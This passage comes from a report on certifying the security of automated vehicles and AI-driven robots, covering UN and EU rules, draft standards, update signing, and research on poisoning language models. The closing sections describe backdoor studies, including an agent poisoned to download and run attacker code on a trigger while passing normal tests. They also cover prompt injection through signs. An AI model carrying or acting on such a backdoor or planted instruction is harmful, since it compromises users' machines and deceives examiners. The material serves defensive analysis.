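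Germany then reported a case in which different authorities had issued the two documents, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. In the server example, the authority approving the car might discover that nobody was really monitoring the server, but if a different authority had issued the management certificate, only that authority could withdraw it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026) describes the solution, which was to require the same authority to issue both documents. The proposal also covers Regulation 156, on software updates.

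Industry associations opposed the change. They argued that a management system covers a whole company and that makers typically use several approval authorities, so each authority would have to approve the same system again. They also argued that the legal consequences would be unclear if somebody challenged one of the certificates. In June 2026 they suggested that the approving authority should instead be able to demand information about the management system, refuse approval if it received too little, and get copies of the maker's reports (GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2026)). This would have given the approving authority the information it needed, but not the power to withdraw the certificate.

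The working party adopted an amended version of the single-authority proposal in September 2026. The World Forum is due to vote on it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026). The change is not yet in force, so an authority may still accept a management certificate from another country.

### The new regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum adopted rules for systems that perform the entire driving task, at least in certain conditions. They include UN Regulation 185, which is for countries that use type approval. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object to the regulation. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force sooner, in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for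 driverless vehicles*).

*UN automated driving regulation* (Gardner, 2026) describes how the maker has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The maker needs a safety management system that covers the driving system from design to the end of its use. It also has to write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. One claim might be that the car stops for pedestrians at night, with evidence from simulations, a test track and public roads. Once the cars are in use, the maker has to monitor how they perform and report safety problems.

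A co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). This gives examiners some freedom to ask about attacks, such as whether the car still stops for pedestrians when a hostile sign is in view. Inside Global Tech explains that regulators check whether the maker has considered "reasonably foreseeable" conditions, but a maker might dispute that such a sign is one of them.

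Inside Global Tech notes that the draft regulation required systems to have cybersecurity and software-update capabilities. The drafters seem to have meant it to work alongside Regulation 155. For example, proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would align reports of security problems with Regulation 155 wherever it applies.

The June text covers remote assistance in much less detail. According to a proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the text refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only one of them, remote termination. In May 2026 the drafting group had already listed remote assistance and connectivity among the subjects that the first version did not address (GlobalAutoRegs (2026)).

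In October the UK proposed sorting remote support into four categories, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises:

- Remote termination disables the automated driving features until somebody lifts the order.
- Remote fleet management means observing the vehicles without driving them.
- Remote assistance gives the system information while it continues to drive.
- Remote driving puts a person elsewhere in control of the vehicle.

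An attacker who hijacks a car's remote-driving link can control the car directly, while one who hijacks its remote-assistance link can feed it misleading information. An attacker with access to remote termination could put a whole fleet out of service. The UK wants countries to agree on definitions first, without adding requirements. Later rules might cover what a car should do if remote support isn't available when it needs it.

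Regulation 155 fills part of this gap. Annex 5 lists the manipulation of remotely operated functions as a threat and requires security controls on systems with remote access. Those controls should help to prevent unauthorised connections, but they do not determine which commands an authorised assistant may give a car.

Another UK paper, dated 30 September 2026, compares Regulation 185's requirements with its provisions on how to assess them. Some requirements have no specific assessment provision, and some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. Authorities will have to work out for themselves how to examine those points, at least until the UN amends the text or its guidance.

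### China and the United States

China does not belong to the 1958 agreement, but it based a national standard on Regulation 155. In May 2022 its expert told the working party that the lack of pass/fail criteria made this difficult, according to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *CS/OTA Task Force* (2026). China also had no access to DETA, so it could not join the authorities' review of one another's methods.

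The resulting standard, GB 44495, has been mandatory for new vehicle types since January 2026. It still requires a management system but adds technical requirements for the vehicle and methods for testing them, so Chinese examiners have more fixed criteria for failing a car. China seems to be taking a similar approach to automated driving. Its representative said in January 2026 that the national regulation would build on the UN's global draft, with additional and more detailed provisions (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

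In the United States, no authority approves a car before it goes on sale. The maker certifies that the car meets the federal safety standards, and the road safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate later and order a recall. The federal standards have no equivalent of Regulation 155. In the Jeep case, for example, the recall came after researchers demonstrated the attack. A US maker can introduce a new defence without waiting for approval, but buyers have no independent confirmation that anyone looked for weaknesses before the car went on sale.

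The US also helped write the global technical regulation on automated driving, which parallels Regulation 185. The regulation is a template, and each country decides whether to turn it into national law. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that the US had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. In July, NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the plans, the possible chapters include safety management, safety cases and remote assistance, but not a separate chapter on cybersecurity.

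### Auditing processes or setting pass marks

The main argument for auditing processes is that attackers change their methods faster than governments can rewrite a regulation. With Unitree's two Bluetooth flaws, for example, an auditor could have asked whether the company had reviewed the whole setup feature after the first report. Manufacturers must also keep monitoring after approval, whereas a laboratory test covers the vehicle only as it was on the day of the test.

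In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed extending this approach to AI. Makers would have an AI management system covering their data, model development, testing and changes, which would avoid separate tests for AI products and new approvals for model updates. This would suit models that change often but, like any management-system audit, would provide only indirect evidence about a particular model.

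One argument against this approach is that Regulation 155 uses terms such as "appropriate", "proportionate" and "sufficient", which leave each authority to set its own minimum. The exchange through DETA exists partly because the regulation sets no common minimum. A manufacturer that can choose among authorities also has an incentive to choose an undemanding one, although no public evidence shows how often this happens.

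The implementation workshops support part of this criticism. The working party organised a technical workshop in 2022 because China had complained about pass/fail criteria. The January 2023 workshop helped to produce the guidance on foreign management certificates, which the single-authority proposal would largely undo. GlobalAutoRegs reports that workshop participants also drafted an amendment to exclude equipment that poses no cybersecurity risk, which suggests that the regulation's scope was unclear. These discussions show that authorities have had trouble applying the rules consistently, but not whether approved cars are easier or harder to hack.

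To improve the quality of the audits, a January 2026 proposal to amend the UN's 1958 agreement called for testing bodies that audit management systems to meet ISO/IEC 17021, an international standard for such auditors. Germany's representative explained that UN regulations increasingly contain process audits, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2025). The change may make auditors' judgements more consistent, but they would still have no common pass mark.

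An authority can use both methods, as China does. Fixed tests work well for familiar faults, such as a car that accepts commands without a login or a key that every unit shares. Audits are more useful for flaws that nobody has found yet, because auditors check whether the maker is looking for such flaws. Neither method is well developed for a driving model that a sign can mislead. Regulation 155 sets no limit on how often such attacks can succeed before a car fails, so an authority would have to judge the maker's own tests and decide how much risk to accept.

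## Which security standards apply to AI systems, and who checks them?

Regulation 155 leaves most attacks on a vehicle's AI to the maker's own list of "other" risks. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that covers AI in many kinds of products and services, names such attacks directly. Article 15(5) requires a high-risk AI system to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider (usually the company that developed the system) must take measures against:

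- data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data
- model poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, also called model evasion, which are inputs designed to make the model go wrong
- confidentiality attacks, which extract information such as training data or hidden instructions
- flaws in the model itself

The article requires solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" but sets no pass mark, so a provider and an examiner could easily disagree about what is appropriate. Technical standards should settle many of these disagreements, but the standards are late, and lawmakers have postponed the duties.

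### When the duties begin

An AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act for two reasons. It may have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recognising people's emotions or sorting job applications. Or it may be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, if that law requires an independent assessment.

The duties were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for products. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Lawmakers explained that the standards were not ready and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the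 AI Act*.

If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new duties until it makes a significant change. A hiring system first sold in November 2027 could still be on sale years later without anyone having checked it against Article 15. Providers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must meet the duties by 2 August 2030 at the latest.

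The amendment also clarified that AI serving only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A language model that plans a delivery robot's route should therefore count if a bad plan could send the robot into traffic, even if the maker describes the model as a way to speed up deliveries.

### The draft standard, clause by clause

The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to turn Article 15(5) into steps that a provider can follow and an examiner can check. CEN and CENELEC, two of Europe's official standards bodies, released it for comment in May 2026 as *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

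Clause 5 sets out the framework, which links threats, vulnerabilities and measures. Under Clause 6, the provider describes the conditions in which the system will operate and identifies the assets that need protection. A binding annex covers assets specific to AI. For the delivery robot, the provider would probably include the model, its training data, its standing instructions and the notes it saves from earlier work.

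Clause 7 covers vulnerabilities and Clause 8 covers threats. The robot's main vulnerability might be that its language model cannot reliably separate instructions from other text. A threat that exploits this would be a stranger who puts up a sign with the words "turn around". Under Clause 9, the provider determines which of the resulting risks are relevant and which it can accept.

Clause 10 covers measures against each of the five problems in Article 15(5), with separate parts on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling attacks. Suppose someone feeds false recordings into the data a company collects from its robot fleet to train the next model. The company could try to prevent this by checking where recordings come from, and detect it by looking for unusual changes in the new model's behaviour. It could respond by halting the model's release, and resolve the problem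 by removing the false recordings and retraining. The draft defines control as limiting the consequences over time, which the company could do by capping the robots' speed regardless of the model's output.

The draft is less detailed about language models. It defines indirect prompt injection clearly, but it covers threats to generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) in one subclause of about a page at most, without the five-part structure, while data poisoning gets more than two pages. The generative AI subclause may be the most important part of the standard for a robot that reads signs and delivery notes.

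Some of the attacks described earlier fit more than one definition. The draft's definition of data poisoning includes data that a system retrieves while in use, which would cover the false site policy in Nagaraja and colleagues' example. A sign with plain written instructions fits the definition of indirect prompt injection much better than that of an adversarial example, which the draft limits to inputs with a small disturbance. A provider that tested only for subtly altered images could miss this kind of attack.

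The draft's main requirements end with a clause on testing and one on documentation. The documentation clause, Clause 12, requires the provider to record the circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, measures and tests, and has a separate part on the instructions for use. An outside examiner would rely heavily on this documentation.

### What the draft leaves to others

The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI, and CEN and CENELEC state that conventional cybersecurity still applies but is outside its scope. Most of the robot takeovers described earlier came from conventional faults such as missing login checks, shared keys and careless cloud permissions. A provider could therefore follow every clause of prEN 18282 and still sell a robot that anyone within Bluetooth range can control. The draft also focuses on "unauthorized third parties", which leaves the maker's own access largely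 to other rules.

Providers may also replace a listed technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure, if they justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is reasonable because nobody has a complete fix for prompt injection and a rigid list would soon be out of date, but it is also the easiest part of the standard to abuse. An independent examiner could reject a weak justification, but when a provider assesses its own system, nobody outside the company has to read the justification before the system goes on sale.

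According to its stated scope, the draft will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate, but its principles include the caveat that no provider can eliminate every risk. These statements are compatible only if an examiner can use the criteria to determine how much remaining risk is too much.

### When the standard could have legal effect

A European standard gives providers who follow it a legal advantage only if it is a *harmonised standard*. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a product following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider can comply in other ways, but then has to show that its approach meets those requirements.

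prEN 18282 does not yet have this status. The catalogue entry for CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) listed it in June as unpublished and not harmonised, with publication planned for 12 January 2027. The draft had gone out for comment on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in the catalogue. In Germany, people could comment until 15 July, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the national standards body's entry for the draft. Even if publication is on time and the citation follows at once, providers of systems with sensitive uses will have less than eleven months to apply the standard before their duties begin.

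To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional and temporary measure, that an AI standard can skip the usual formal vote if the comment stage has a positive outcome. Comments on the draft then have to wait for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, its first edition may not change in response to a reviewer who argued in June that a page on generative AI was too little.

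To avoid rejecting standards late in the process, the European Commission told a standards meeting that it would check before the comment stage whether each AI standard it had requested was eligible for harmonisation, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). This matters to outsiders because a harmonised standard can in practice determine what "appropriate" protection means.

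### Two laws that cover the rest of the robot

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also adopted in 2024, covers most of the conventional security that prEN 18282 leaves out. It applies to nearly all hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, and its main obligations apply from 11 December 2027. Cars with type approval are exempt because Regulation 155 already covers them.

Before selling a connected robot, the maker will have to assess its cybersecurity risks and keep that assessment on file. The robot must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities and must come with secure default settings. The maker must keep out unauthorised users, protect data and commands against tampering, and limit the ways in. The maker must also have a way to deliver security updates, a list of the robot's software components and a policy for handling reports of flaws. Unitree's robots, which shared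 one built-in Bluetooth key and ran commands from strangers, would have had difficulty meeting these requirements.

The Cyber Resilience Act also counts remote data processing as part of a product if the maker designed it or is responsible for it, and the product could not perform one of its functions without it. SharkNinja's cloud service for sending commands to vacuums would probably qualify, so an assessment would have to include the permissions that let one vacuum control another.

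Under the amended AI Act, a high-risk system that fulfils certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. The European Parliament and Council explain that this applies only as far as the maker's declaration under the Cyber Resilience Act covers those requirements. An examiner should therefore read the declaration closely, because good evidence about passwords and encryption does little to show whether a sign can mislead the robot.

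The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals with attacks that could cause physical danger. Connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, must not create a hazard. The maker must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or deliberate corruption, and the machine must record any intervention in that software. Its control system must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to create a hazard. A civilian robot with the Vision 60's flaws, which let an intruder lock out the operator, would be hard to approve under these rules. Secretly watching its camera feeds would create no physical hazard, so the Cyber Resilience Act would cover that problem instead.

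The July amendment also means that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI will no longer apply directly to machinery, including robots. Instead, the Commission must write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until there are separate AI standards for machinery, makers may use those written for the AI Act. prEN 18282 could therefore help a robot maker show compliance if the EU cites it, even though Article 15 itself does not apply to the robot.

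### Voluntary standards

ETSI, a European standards body, published EN 304 223 at the end of 2025. The standard developed from a British government code of practice, and its 13 principles cover an AI system from its design to the disposal of its data and models. For example, developers should keep track of their assets, document their data and prompts, secure their supply chain and test a system before release, and operators should monitor how it behaves. Unlike prEN 18282, EN 304 223 combines conventional and AI-specific security. Its requirements apply to both the system and the people who build and run it. Despite the "EN" in its name, it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, and companies can choose whether to follow it.

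In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance that is voluntary for private companies. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework mainly covers how an organisation governs, identifies, measures and manages risks. NIST's more recent work deals more directly with the security of particular systems. In August 2025 it proposed sets of security controls for different uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. It based them on a catalogue of controls that federal agencies must already use, so they could become important for companies that sell to the government. In December 2025 it released a preliminary draft on applying its general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST does not certify products or companies against any of these documents.

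ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for a company's AI management system. The standard is voluntary. A company can hire an independent body to audit that system and issue a certificate, which covers the company and not its products.

In *CEDAR-42001*, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2026) examined what such an audit can miss. They invented a company, Meridian Robotics, which runs a fleet of mobile robots, and wrote the records an auditor might find there. They then broke the standard into 159 questions and answered each from the records. Meridian met the requirement on 143 of them, or 89.9%.

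For each of those 143 answers, the researchers rated how well Meridian monitored the practice, improved it and coordinated it across the different parts of the robot system. Only 49 (34.3%) reached their "high assurance" category. The researchers chose the threshold themselves, and four other ways of calculating the result gave shares from 22.4% to 46.2%. Because Meridian is an invented company, these percentages cannot show how common the problem is among real ones. Seven of the other answers were also major failures, which would normally delay a certificate until the company had corrected them.

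In the invented case, Meridian had an independent emergency-stop system and had validated its robots' stopping distances. But it did not monitor how well its AI models performed in use, and it had no defined procedures for remote operation. It had also left the fleet's communication network outside the scope of its management system, although that network carried the commands and stop messages. A company defines this scope itself, so anyone relying on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate should check whether the scope includes the remote connection.

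Even a perfect score would not show that the robots were secure. Surve and colleagues stress that neither the standard nor their own method tests for software vulnerabilities or resistance to attack. They recommend using audit results to decide where technical tests are most needed. For Meridian, a good first test would be a penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) of the communication network.

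### When the maker checks itself

EU law often lets makers assess their own products. When it requires an outside assessment, a *notified body* usually does it. This is an independent organisation, often a commercial testing company, that a national authority has designated.

Among the sensitive uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, including those that identify people remotely or read their emotions, may need an outside assessment. A provider that has fully applied harmonised standards can assess its biometric system itself. Without such standards, it must have a notified body assess the system. Providers of hiring systems and the other listed uses assess themselves whether or not they have applied harmonised standards.

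AI in products such as toys and medical devices follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. If that law lets a maker assess its own product because it has applied harmonised standards, the maker can still do so when the product contains high-risk AI. However, it must also have applied harmonised standards or official common specifications covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. prEN 18282 would cover only the cybersecurity requirements, so delays to the other standards could send more makers to notified bodies for outside assessment.

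The maker of a delivery robot would probably do most of the security assessment itself. The Cyber Resilience Act requires outside assessment for some products, such as firewalls, but delivery robots are not on its lists. The Machinery Regulation also lets makers assess most machines themselves, but it requires assessment by a notified body if machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. That might include a system that learns to recognise pedestrians and stops the robot for them, although a maker could argue that a model is not self-evolving if it no longer learns after sale.

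Notified bodies also need expertise in the kind of AI they assess. The amended AI Act introduces codes for the kinds of AI that each body may assess, with one code for generative AI and another for emerging technologies, including AI agents. A body designated only for image recognition could not assess an agent. Bodies that already assess products under other EU laws can assess high-risk AI in those products for now, if they meet certain conditions. They must apply for designation under the AI Act within 18 months of the amendment taking effect, or by late January 2028.

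If a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and the system needs an outside assessment, the Commission's AI Office is responsible for that assessment. A notified body does the work on the Office's behalf, and the company pays. This special arrangement does not apply to AI in robots and other products covered by the laws in Annex I.

### What one self-assessment found

*Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) assesses an emotion-recognition system for an art installation in which a film changes with the viewer's facial expression. The researchers used a catalogue of questions from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation. The catalogue has six dimensions, including safety and security, but they examined only reliability and fairness, partly for lack of time.

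The original software was no longer under development, so it was rebuilt. The rebuilt model chose the right one of four emotions about 54% of the time, which had looked acceptable on paper. Technical tests then revealed a weakness that the documented accuracy alone did not show. The model's confidence in its answers was only about 27%, when guessing among four options would give 25%.

The researchers changed the model and its training data. Accuracy rose to 68%, above the 60% minimum, and confidence rose to 78.7%. They treated the higher confidence as a sign of reliability, but if 78.7% is the average over all answers, the new model is more confident than its accuracy justifies. For people aged 70 or over, it was right only 46% of the time. The researchers could not find more training data for that age group, and they accepted the result because older people were not the installation's main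 audience.

The system passed on both dimensions. Autischer and colleagues say this does not amount to compliance with the AI Act, because the catalogue is not a harmonised standard and they did not follow the official procedure. The exercise led to a better model, which is a good argument for self-assessment during development. It is weaker evidence for a buyer, because the same team built the system, chose which dimensions to examine and judged the result. A buyer who saw only the word "certified" might also assume that somebody had tested whether an attacker could manipulate the model, which nobody did.

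## How is an update kept from becoming an attack?

To fix a flaw like Unitree's, a maker has to send new firmware to every robot, and an intruder could use the same channel to send hostile software. Engineers have good defences against this for ordinary software, but those defences don't fully protect AI systems. An AI system's behaviour depends on much more than code, and its model can be harmful even when every file is exactly the one the maker released.

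### From build to installation

Suppose the maker of the delivery robot has fixed a flaw in its braking software. The maker's build servers turn the programmers' code into a package. The maker computes the package's digital fingerprint and signs it with a private key, a secret number that nobody else should have. Each robot stores the matching public key, which it can use to check signatures but not to create them. If someone alters the package on the way, its fingerprint no longer matches the signed one and the robot rejects it.

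But last year's version also has a genuine signature, so an attacker could reinstall it and exploit a flaw the maker has since fixed. The Update Framework's *Security*, a page in the documentation for an open software update design, calls this a rollback attack. To prevent it, the maker signs a version number along with the fingerprint, and the robot rejects any version older than the newest it has seen. Attackers can exploit this rule too with a fast-forward attack, in which they announce a very high version number so that the robot rejects later genuine updates as out of date.

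An attacker can also use a freeze attack, which hides a new fix from a robot by answering every request for updates with the same old information. Makers therefore put an expiry date on the signed information. If that date passes without fresh information, the robot can detect that something may be wrong, although it still doesn't have the fix. This check only works if the robot has the correct date. The deployment advice for Uptane, an update system for vehicles, is to give each unit a fairly recent time as soon as it is switched on.

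A careful maker sends the package to a few robots and watches their telemetry for faults before releasing it to the rest. This staged release limits the damage from an honest mistake, and sometimes from an attack, but it would not catch a malicious package programmed to activate a month later.

The robot should also keep its previous software, so that it can recover if the new version fails to start. This conflicts with the protection against rollback, because an attacker might make the new version fail in order to bring back an old flaw. One solution is to let the robot go back to the old version only until the new one has started successfully. If a fault appears later, the maker can release the old code again under a higher version number.

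### The Update Framework and Uptane

None of these checks helps if one key signs everything and someone steals it. The Update Framework, or TUF, is designed on the assumption that thefts will happen. It divides the signing among four roles, described in The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata*:

- Root lists the keys that each role may use and how many of them must sign.
- Targets lists the fingerprints and sizes of the update files.
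- Snapshot lists the current versions of the targets lists, so that an attacker can't combine files from different dates.
- Timestamp identifies the latest snapshot and expires quickly.

The maker can keep most of the keys offline, for example on devices in a safe. The timestamp key is usually online, where it is easier to steal, because a server has to re-sign the timestamp file at regular intervals. A thief with only this key can't add a hostile package, because adding one requires a signature on the targets list. The thief could present old information as current, but only until the files signed offline expire.

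*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, a blog post from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls this regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part" of the design because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The extra work is easier to justify for a robot that needs a braking fix than for a text editor.

A car contains many small computers, and its maker may want to choose a different set of updates for each vehicle. Doing this on demand requires keeping a key online, where it is easier to steal. The Linux Foundation's slides *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) explain that earlier systems forced makers to choose between customising updates and withstanding a break-in.

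Uptane avoids this choice by using two repositories. The Image repository uses offline keys to sign information about all available updates for all vehicles. The Director repository has online keys and selects the updates each vehicle should install. The vehicle's main computer checks both and installs a file only if they agree on it.

### What a thief can do with one key, and with two

Suppose the delivery robot's maker uses Uptane and, for simplicity, each repository signs with a single key. Suppose also that a thief has broken into the update server and can answer the robots' requests for updates. In an older system with only one key, the thief could then install anything on every robot by stealing that key.

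A thief with only the Director's key can sign an order to install a hostile package, but the robot will refuse it because the package's fingerprint isn't in the Image repository's list. The thief can still withhold updates, or order a genuine but unsuitable combination, such as a new route planner with a motor controller it has never been tested with. That might put robots out of service, but it does not let the thief run hostile code. A thief with only the Image repository's key can add a hostile package to the list, but no robot will install it without an order from the Director.

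A thief with both keys can list the hostile package and order the robots to install it. They will find that everything matches.

The maker can make this harder by requiring signatures from two of three Image keys. The thief would then need the Director's key and two Image keys. This helps only if the Image keys are kept in different places, because otherwise a thief could get all three by stealing one laptop. After discovering a theft, the maker uses the root keys to sign a new list of valid keys, and the robots stop accepting the stolen ones. If the thief also has enough root keys, the maker may have to visit every robot. Uptane's demonstration software lets engineers try out several of these situations, including a stolen Director key, a break-in at both repositories and the recovery afterwards, according to its instructions on Ecosyste.ms.

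The example assumes that the robot's main computer makes the full check. Uptane lets smaller units store only the Director's list and rely on the main computer to compare it with the Image repository's list. If the thief also controlled the main computer, the Director's key would be enough to install hostile software on a motor controller that relies on it this way. Units with even less storage cannot verify anything themselves and, according to Uptane, have weaker guarantees. An examiner who reads that a robot "uses Uptane" should therefore ask which of its computers make the full check.

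### Updates that are not code

A new file of model weights is clearly an update to an AI system. It may replace the whole model or be an adapter, a small add-on that adjusts the existing weights. Either kind can be signed and checked in the same way as code.

Companies are less consistent about text. A *system prompt* contains the standing instructions that a language model receives before it reads anything else. It is often stored on the maker's server, where an employee can change it in seconds without sending anything to the device. A tool description describes what an outside tool does and when the model should use it. Suppose the description of the robot's bin-unlocking tool limits its use to after the customer enters a code. Someone who deleted that condition could change when the bin opens without changing the weights or the program. If another company provides the tool, it may be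 able to edit the description without telling the robot's maker.

Configuration files can act as updates too. The AWS security notice *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software behind Amazon's coding assistant. If a user opened a malicious project and chose to trust it, the software could automatically run commands from the project's configuration files.

Retrieved data, which the system looks up while it works, changes most often. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of attacks on generative AI, describes one called PoisonedRAG that succeeded more than 90% of the time after the attacker planted five documents for each target question. The maker can sign its own maps and site rules, but not the web pages and door signs that a robot reads. An examiner therefore needs to know which of these files, prompts and sources the update checks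 cover.

### What a signature on a model proves

To sign a model, the maker computes a fingerprint of each file and signs the list. A valid signature proves that somebody with the maker's key approved exactly these files. This prevents an attacker from swapping the weights on a download server, but it doesn't show how the model behaves. The Update Framework acknowledges that trusting a downloaded file means assuming its provider has no malicious intent.

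Even a well-intentioned maker may not know what its model has learned. An attacker may have poisoned the training data to implant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Once the maker signs such a model, the robot will accept it as genuine and reject any attempt by others to alter it.

### How few documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of whether poisoning becomes harder as models grow. Many people had expected it to, because larger models learn from more text and they assumed an attacker would have to supply a fixed percentage of it. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion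 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and the larger ones learned from proportionally more text.

The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. Each started with a piece of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. To test this, they gave each model 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

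The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of all four sizes, and the score had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text for the largest model, which was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

In fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a finished model to a task, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 poisoned examples for a similar backdoor in models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Adapters may need even fewer. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*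 (2026) found that 15 examples were enough to implant a reliable backdoor in an adapter for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 23 in an adapter for a smaller model.

The effect 250 documents could have on a commercial product is much less clear. Making a model produce gibberish is a nuisance, but far less serious than hijacking it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, they implanted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and additional training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model a complex scheme for stealing data.

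Anthropic also argues that attackers' main difficulty is getting their documents into the training data, and that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data afterwards. But inserting the documents may not cost much. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images, for about $60.

### A backdoor in an agent

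In an October 2026 follow-up, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters and turned them into agents that carry out requests by writing computer commands. They poisoned only the initial training text and kept all later training clean. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's website, which would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

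One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could easily appear in a request from someone who works with Anthropic's software, so the attacker would not have to send the agent anything. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text, the largest agent wrote the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of the test prompts, and on a single try it did so 50.9% of the time on average. When the trigger was a rare string of characters hidden in material attached to an unrelated task, the rate over 32 tries was only 10.5%.

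The attack's success depended heavily on the form of the poisoned documents. Sample conversations between a user and an agent had a success rate of only 3.2% for the file-path trigger. The 92.7% came from ordinary-looking technical documents that presented the link between the trigger and the command as a fact. These are also harder to filter out, because they don't look like attacks.

The new study did not reproduce the 250-document result in agents. The backdoor never worked in the five runs with 250 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest agent wrote the command on 1.4% of prompts. The main experiment used 0.1%, or roughly 500,000 documents.

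The effect of a fixed number of documents also varied between models. With the rare trigger and 50,000 documents, the success rate was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. Each figure comes from a single training run, so chance may explain much of the variation. Hu and colleagues expect larger commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, because the success rate at a fixed share of 0.1% increased with model size, but they could not afford to test this.

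Their control tests matter more for certification. On ordinary command-line tasks, the finished agents never wrote the malicious command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. A laboratory that tested the agents only on normal tasks would have passed them. Hu and colleagues advise treating the origin of training text as part of an agent's security, which seems sensible because an examiner can't try every possible trigger. A certifier could at least ask for records of where the text came from.

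Checking each dataset separately might not be enough either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. When they added 100,000 harmless lists written for other users, the model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never on control prompts.

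Clarke and colleagues suggest that the harmless lists provide a contrast. When every example has the name Michael, nothing in the data ties the unusual behaviour to the name rather than to the task of listing numbers. The harmless examples contain the same task without the name or the behaviour. A robot maker might therefore buy a dataset, train a test model on it, find nothing wrong, and then create a backdoor by adding its own clean data. The most dangerous behaviour in these experiments was much rarer. With examples of cheating on tasks, adding clean data raised the share of misaligned answers under the trigger instructions from 6.7% to 15.7%.

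### The Amazon Q release

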